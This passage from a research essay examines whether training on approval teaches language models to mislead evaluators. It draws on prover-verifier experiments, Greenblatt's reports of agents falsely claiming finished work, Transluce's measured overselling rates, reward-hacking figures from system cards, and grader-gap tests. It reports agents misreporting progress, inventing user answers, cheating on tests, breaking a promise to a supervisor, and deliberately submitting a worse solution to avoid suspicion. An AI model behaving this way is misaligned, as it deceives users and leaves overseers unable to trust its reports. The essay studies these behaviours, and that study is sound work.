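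First, the reward model never saw the story. It received only the question, the two options and the argument from the model in training, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but had no way to check them. The original paper's table of training data omits the story from the reward model's inputs. But the table also omits it for the model in training, which did see part of the story, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

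Second, the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough to determine the answer. So on most questions, the model in training could only guess an answer and argue for it.

This setup removes the first-round gain seen in the selection example. Selection can make correct answers more common only if the reward distinguishes them from wrong ones and the model can produce them other than by chance. Neither condition held for most questions here, so training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments were.

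Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose past 70%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was barely above chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full stories.

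The original researchers stand by their interpretation. They replied that they had deliberately built flawed supervision into the experiment to study its effects, and had never rewarded or prompted the model to mislead anyone. They argued that people with little time can't check long documents either, so a reward model without the document is a fair stand-in for them. They also pointed out that common training software shortens texts in this way, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

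The reply makes a stronger case about the reward model than about the shortened stories. A hurried evaluator does resemble a judge who can't see the document, although she can still look up a quotation or two. But her lack of time doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer, since a company that wants a summary of a 200-page contract gives the model the whole contract.

The critique reran only one of the three comparisons and included no human evaluators, so it shows that correctness can rise, but not how the false positive rate changed. Both could have gone up. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 70% while the false positive rate rises from 41% to 65%, as it did in the original study. The share of all answers that are wrong and approved would barely change, from 20.5% to 19.5%, even though the model would be much better at the task.

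### Poor means of checking, or ordinary RLHF?

The results on reading passages are still evidence about evaluators who lack the means to check. The trained model interacted only with an automatic reward, never with the people who judged it, yet the persuasive habits it learned worked on those people even though they had the passage in front of them. The results apply most directly when a reward model has no access to the relevant source, or when nobody has given the model what it needs to be right. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF with a capable model, a reward model that can read the document, and labels from people who checked at least some of it.

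The programming result holds up better, though the same critics found problems with it too. The training software cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun this experiment, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The control, which was trained on true correctness, supports their view if it used the same limits. In that case the length cap should have made its programs misleading too, but they misled people far less.

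The programming reward was also a simple rule, passing the two easiest tests, rather than a reward model trained on many people's verdicts. A reward model might have penalized unreadable code. But the rule closely matched what these evaluators did, and a developer who collects approval from people who run two or three quick tests would reward much the same thing.

The evidence supports the premise under some conditions, but how large the effect is under normal conditions remains open. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how much it affects models in standard training. Testing this would require repeating their corrected experiment with human judges and measuring correctness and the false positive rate before and after training.

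### Training for correctness and for checkability

A developer with gold labels might train on correctness alone, rather than approval, to avoid rewarding convincing errors. But this can leave people less able to spot the errors that remain. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right final answer. The model became very accurate, but its written solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible.

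The researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The contractors reliably judged solutions the model wrote before training, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions it wrote afterward. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where people's judgement would have been most useful.

In the control by Wen and colleagues, training on correctness had milder effects. Evaluators of programs became better calibrated, and evaluators of answers more often said they were unsure, because the explanations had not improved. In both studies, rewarding correct answers gave the model no reason to persuade people, but also no reason to write clearly for them.

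Kirchner and colleagues tried to get both by training the model against a small checker. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. They train a *verifier*, a much smaller language model, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using known answers.
2. They train the large model, the *prover*, in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
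3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, correctly labelled, and begin again with fresh copies of both models.

In the selection example, this changes the two approval rates that caused the problem. The verifier learns from the convincing errors that the sneaky role produces, so the approval rate for such errors drops below 90%. The helpful role teaches the model to write correct solutions that a limited checker can follow, so the approval rate for correct solutions rises above 70%.

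Over the rounds, the contractors got better and faster at judging the helpful solutions, and by the end they judged these as well as solutions from the untrained model. The helpful model was much more accurate than the untrained model but less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Solutions that were clear to a small model were also clear to people, which is encouraging because neither model was trained on human judgments of clarity. However, people got worse at catching the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. That test was a pilot with design flaws, but it suggests that a method that makes errors easier to hide from a small model also makes them easier to hide from people.

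The verifier worked when it had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because such a small model can't check the work at all. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were hard for people to read.

The same paper has an experiment closer to plain RLHF, in which the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until its accuracy collapsed to below 20%, then labelled a balanced sample of its solutions and used them to train a new verifier. The collapse generally took longer in later rounds. Eventually, with verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size, training ran for all 8,000 steps without a collapse.

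This is the later part of the selection example, with a small model as the evaluator. It also suggests that collecting new gold labels on the outputs that currently win approval could help, because a verifier trained once, on the starting model's solutions, had never seen the errors that later fooled it. This remedy did not clearly help people in another flawed pilot, where contractors judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than those from earlier ones.

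All of this work used arithmetic word problems with known answers, which the contractors could probably have checked themselves given more than 45 seconds. For long contracts, the labels in the third step would be far more expensive. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this. They also suggest having one model work out the answer, even if its reasoning is hard to follow, and a second rewrite that reasoning for people. That might avoid the legibility tax, provided the second model doesn't make wrong answers convincing.

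## Whether current models seek approval, and whether they do so strategically

The experiments on training for approval mostly used small models and artificial rewards. Models in everyday use also falsely claim success, but that alone doesn't show that they learned to seek approval.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to update 40 files in a program and run the tests. The agent updates 31 files, never runs the tests and reports that everything is done. The user reads the report and approves.

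The false report may come from habit. If confident reports earned more approval in training than reports that admitted gaps, a non-strategic model would have learned to write confident reports and would now do so regardless of who is judging.

It may instead come from *grader-seeking*. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. A grader-seeking model bases its actions on the information it has about what the grader rewards. For example, a model with information that the grader reads only the final report might tailor the report to score well. This is strategic in a limited sense, since it needs no long-term plan.

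Or the agent may be unable to keep track of 40 files, so nothing in its calculations marks the other nine as unfinished.

| Observation | Habit | Grader-seeking | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks whether it updated all 40 files | It can usually answer correctly | It can answer correctly, but might not | It often answers wrongly |
| It comes to believe that graders reward admitting gaps | Little change | It admits more gaps | Little change |
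| Its errors about its own progress | Mostly make the work look finished | Mostly fit what it thinks graders reward | Go in both directions |

These tests are imperfect. A direct question may prompt the agent to look again, so a correct answer shows that it could have known, not that it knew when it wrote the report. Changing the agent's beliefs about what graders reward is also difficult, because a model driven by habit may follow a sentence about this in the prompt as an instruction. One agent can also have all three problems at once.

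### Greenblatt's account of overselling

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes many false reports of this kind. He relied mainly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and partly on what other people told him. He often has agents work alone for a long time on large, difficult tasks, which he thinks makes the problems more common and more visible than in ordinary programming. His essay is good evidence that the behaviour exists, but it doesn't show how often a typical user encounters it.

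In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch to other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, and the existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really converted the program, it said it hadn't. Another agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the setup was done, although the script had printed errors. It could describe the failure as soon as he asked.

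Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, a tendency across many kinds of task to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He saw it mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check. The agents answered correctly when asked directly, which suggests that inability isn't the whole explanation. But he admits that in many of his examples he can't tell whether the cause was a lack of ability or a misdirected drive.

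He thinks most of this behaviour comes from a jumble of habits and motives that did well in training, and he doesn't see a coherent goal or intentional sabotage behind it. He also observed that when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, agents often made excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist, but responded much more readily when a human user merely hinted at a problem. A grader-seeking model might do this if it expected people's opinions to affect its score more than an AI reviewer's, but so might a model whose habits depend on who is writing to it.

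He thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. He noticed that agents tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially when it was hard to see whether they had done them. Suppose an agent succeeds at a tricky part half the time, and the grader rejects every visible failure but notices only 30% of omissions. The agent then earns approval 50% of the time if it attempts the part, and 70% of the time if it skips the part without saying so. A model can learn to skip the part without representing the grader at all.

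Greenblatt inferred this cause from the agents' behaviour, and he isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers graded their current training tasks perfectly. Limits on how much text the models could handle may also explain some of the behaviour. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching its limit, perhaps because exceeding it had led to failure in training. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, an improvement he attributes mostly to its higher limit.

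He also had other AI agents review the work. This helped, but persuasive write-ups misled some reviewers, and runs that involved cheating could look better while accomplishing less. He estimates that tailoring the prompts and reviews to his own tasks solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70% that within a year (by April 2027) this behaviour would be much rarer, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45% that it would almost disappear. Both predictions concern tasks that are as demanding for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about the result.

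### Ability, incentives and direct review

In the comments on the essay, one reader distinguished agents that don't try very hard from agents that try and make innocent mistakes. The reader argued that innocent mistakes might be the more serious problem, because people can already notice overselling on fairly easy tasks, so developers can work on fixing it. A model that tries hard but lacks the ability may produce flawed solutions that look right both to people and to the model itself, in which case asking it whether the work is sound wouldn't reveal the mistakes.

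*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by Greenblatt's Redwood Research colleague Alex Mallen, also separates these causes. A model may lack good methods for hard-to-check work because training gave it little useful feedback there, or it may hardly try. A model that wants to score well would usually guess how someone might check its work and try to pass. But if the checks are weak and training penalizes long answers, doing little may be the best way to score well. Careless work could therefore have any of these three causes.

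Commercial pressure may solve part of the problem. Customers lose time when an agent leaves work unfinished, so developers have a reason to fix this. In an appendix, Greenblatt says he expects this pressure to help, perhaps a lot, but not to be enough. For instance, developers could collect better labels for tasks that are fairly easy to verify and still not improve performance on the rest. He sees more hope in general methods that make good behaviour carry over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. The incentive also depends on customers noticing the failure, and a company won't complain that a summary left out the schedule on page 171 if it never learns about that schedule.

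Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, takes a more favourable view of current models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he wrote in 2025, before Greenblatt's essay. He considers most current models fairly well aligned and thinks people can still understand what they are doing by reviewing it directly. Some records of a model's work are so long that a reviewer benefits from AI help, but he thinks this is because the model does a great deal, not because its work is beyond human understanding. He worries much more about future models whose work people can't follow.

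The two views are compatible. Greenblatt found the unfinished work when he looked closely, as Hubinger would expect. But reviews during training may be more hurried than his, and a model can learn from them to oversell its work even if a more thorough review would have caught every false claim.

### How often agents claim success falsely

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) reports how often coding agents oversell their work in real use. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 judge records of coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and from Transluce's own work. A session counted as overselling if the agent gave the user a materially better picture of the work than the record supported, when it could easily have given an accurate one.

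| | Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In one of the milder cases, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar as "verified working", although it couldn't see the page without logging in. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user before planning a project, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved them all as the user's decisions.

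The judge was a language model, so some of its verdicts are probably wrong. But it flagged only 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than that share of the sessions without overselling. If it was no stricter with SWE-chat, false alarms account for at most about 6 of the 35 percentage points there, though Fiedler's results show that a judge's error rates can differ between sets of outputs. The large difference between the two collections may come from their users and tasks. Such differences also make comparisons between models unreliable, but the judge did find overselling in 34.5% of the 3,741 SWE-chat sessions that used Opus 4.6. This supports Greenblatt's claim that overselling is common and suggests that it isn't limited to unusual projects like his.

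The rubric counts only claims that the agent could easily have got right, so inability should explain few of these cases. But the judge didn't have to decide whether the agent meant to mislead anyone, so we can't tell from the rates whether the agent was acting out of habit or trying to win the grader's approval.

Developers also publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model reads the record of a coding session containing failures that a user would probably miss, and then summarizes the work. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, 4.6%. The drop fits Greenblatt's expectation that developers will quickly fix the failures that are easiest to measure. However, the model in this test can find the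 failures in the record, so a low rate doesn't show how it reports on work whose quality is in doubt.

Cheating has fallen less. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on coding problems that cannot be solved without cheating. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them and Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. These rates don't measure false reports, since an agent can cheat and admit it.

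Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found "no new concerning alignment properties". Greenblatt gives two reasons for caution about such conclusions. The cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 led him to expect better behaviour than he saw. Models also misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, so a fixed set of tests may reveal less as models improve.

Studies by other organizations disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several comparisons. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other. A third found that more capable models cheat less. The review also includes a 2025 test in which a model cheated 80% of the time, and 70% of the time when the prompt asked it not to "reward hack". The model's failure to follow the instruction reliably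 could come from a strong habit or from a belief that the grader would reward cheating anyway.

### The grader gap

To test for grader-seeking, researchers need to change what a model believes about its grader without telling it what to do. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They kept the beliefs out of the prompt because models can recognize such statements as a test. One model, for example, reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

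Instead, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. The documents described what different parties prefer but didn't show AI models acting on those preferences. Many concerned harmless choices of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and both work.

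The researchers made two copies of each model. Copy A learned that OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops. Copy B learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers define the difference between the copies as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

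*f* is a feature such as using comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader's preference, and D is an opposing party's. If copy A uses comprehensions 70% of the time and copy B uses them 40% of the time, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that uses comprehensions purely out of habit would use them equally often in both copies, so the gap would be zero.

The experiments include an opposing party because a model that learns only what the grader wants may conclude that users want the same thing, and follow the grader's preference to please users. In early experiments with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and began using comprehensions.

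The researchers tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on average, so the method doesn't always identify whom a model was trained to please.

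They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's model o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew as training went on, though the rise was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. Gaps between parties other than the grader, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents.

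The researchers also tested honesty, using documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, or the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
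|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion. It may have already expected the grader to reward completion, or it may have had a strong habit of finishing tasks. Either way, learning that the grader rewards honesty changed what it did in most runs. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

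Training a model to cheat can also increase the gap. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by altering the tests, which it learned to do. The trained model's average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The invented documents didn't mention this way of cheating, so the model seems to have learned something broader than how to alter tests. The gap rose much less, from 2 points to 15, in Kimi K2.5, another open model that Redwood had trained in the same way.

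### Beliefs and habits together

These experiments show that a model's beliefs about a grader can affect its behaviour, which habit alone can't explain. They don't show why the model follows the grader. It might treat a good score as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both. The grader in their documents was an automatic one for code, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether models seek human approval.

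The grader gap also doesn't measure habits. A model that falsely reports success on 60% of unfinished tasks, whatever it believes about its grader, has a grader gap of zero despite its false reports. If another model's rate is 75% when it believes that graders reward claims of success and 60% when it believes they reward admitting that work is unfinished, its grader gap is 15 points. The other 60 points could come from habit, inability or a failure to recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, which is a way to cheat without representing a grader.

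The o3 results come from one training run, on mostly short tasks, and from checkpoints without safety training, so they may not apply to the models people use. System cards contain some evidence about more recent models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though it hadn't written about being graded. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation was influencing what it did.

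The system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a clearer case of strategic behavior. A model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of overselling is unlikely to explain this, but a single case doesn't show how often models behave this way.

The grader-gap experiment didn't test the models Greenblatt used, but the same method could be applied to the agent with 40 files. Researchers could teach one copy that graders reward claims of success and another that they reward admitting gaps, give both the same large tasks, and count the false reports. If the rates were similar, and both copies answered correctly when asked whether they had finished, habit would be the most likely explanation. But models seem to recall the documents less reliably in complex settings,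 and Greenblatt saw the most overselling on large, complex tasks. A small difference in false reports on those tasks might only mean that the copies hadn't used what they learned about the grader.
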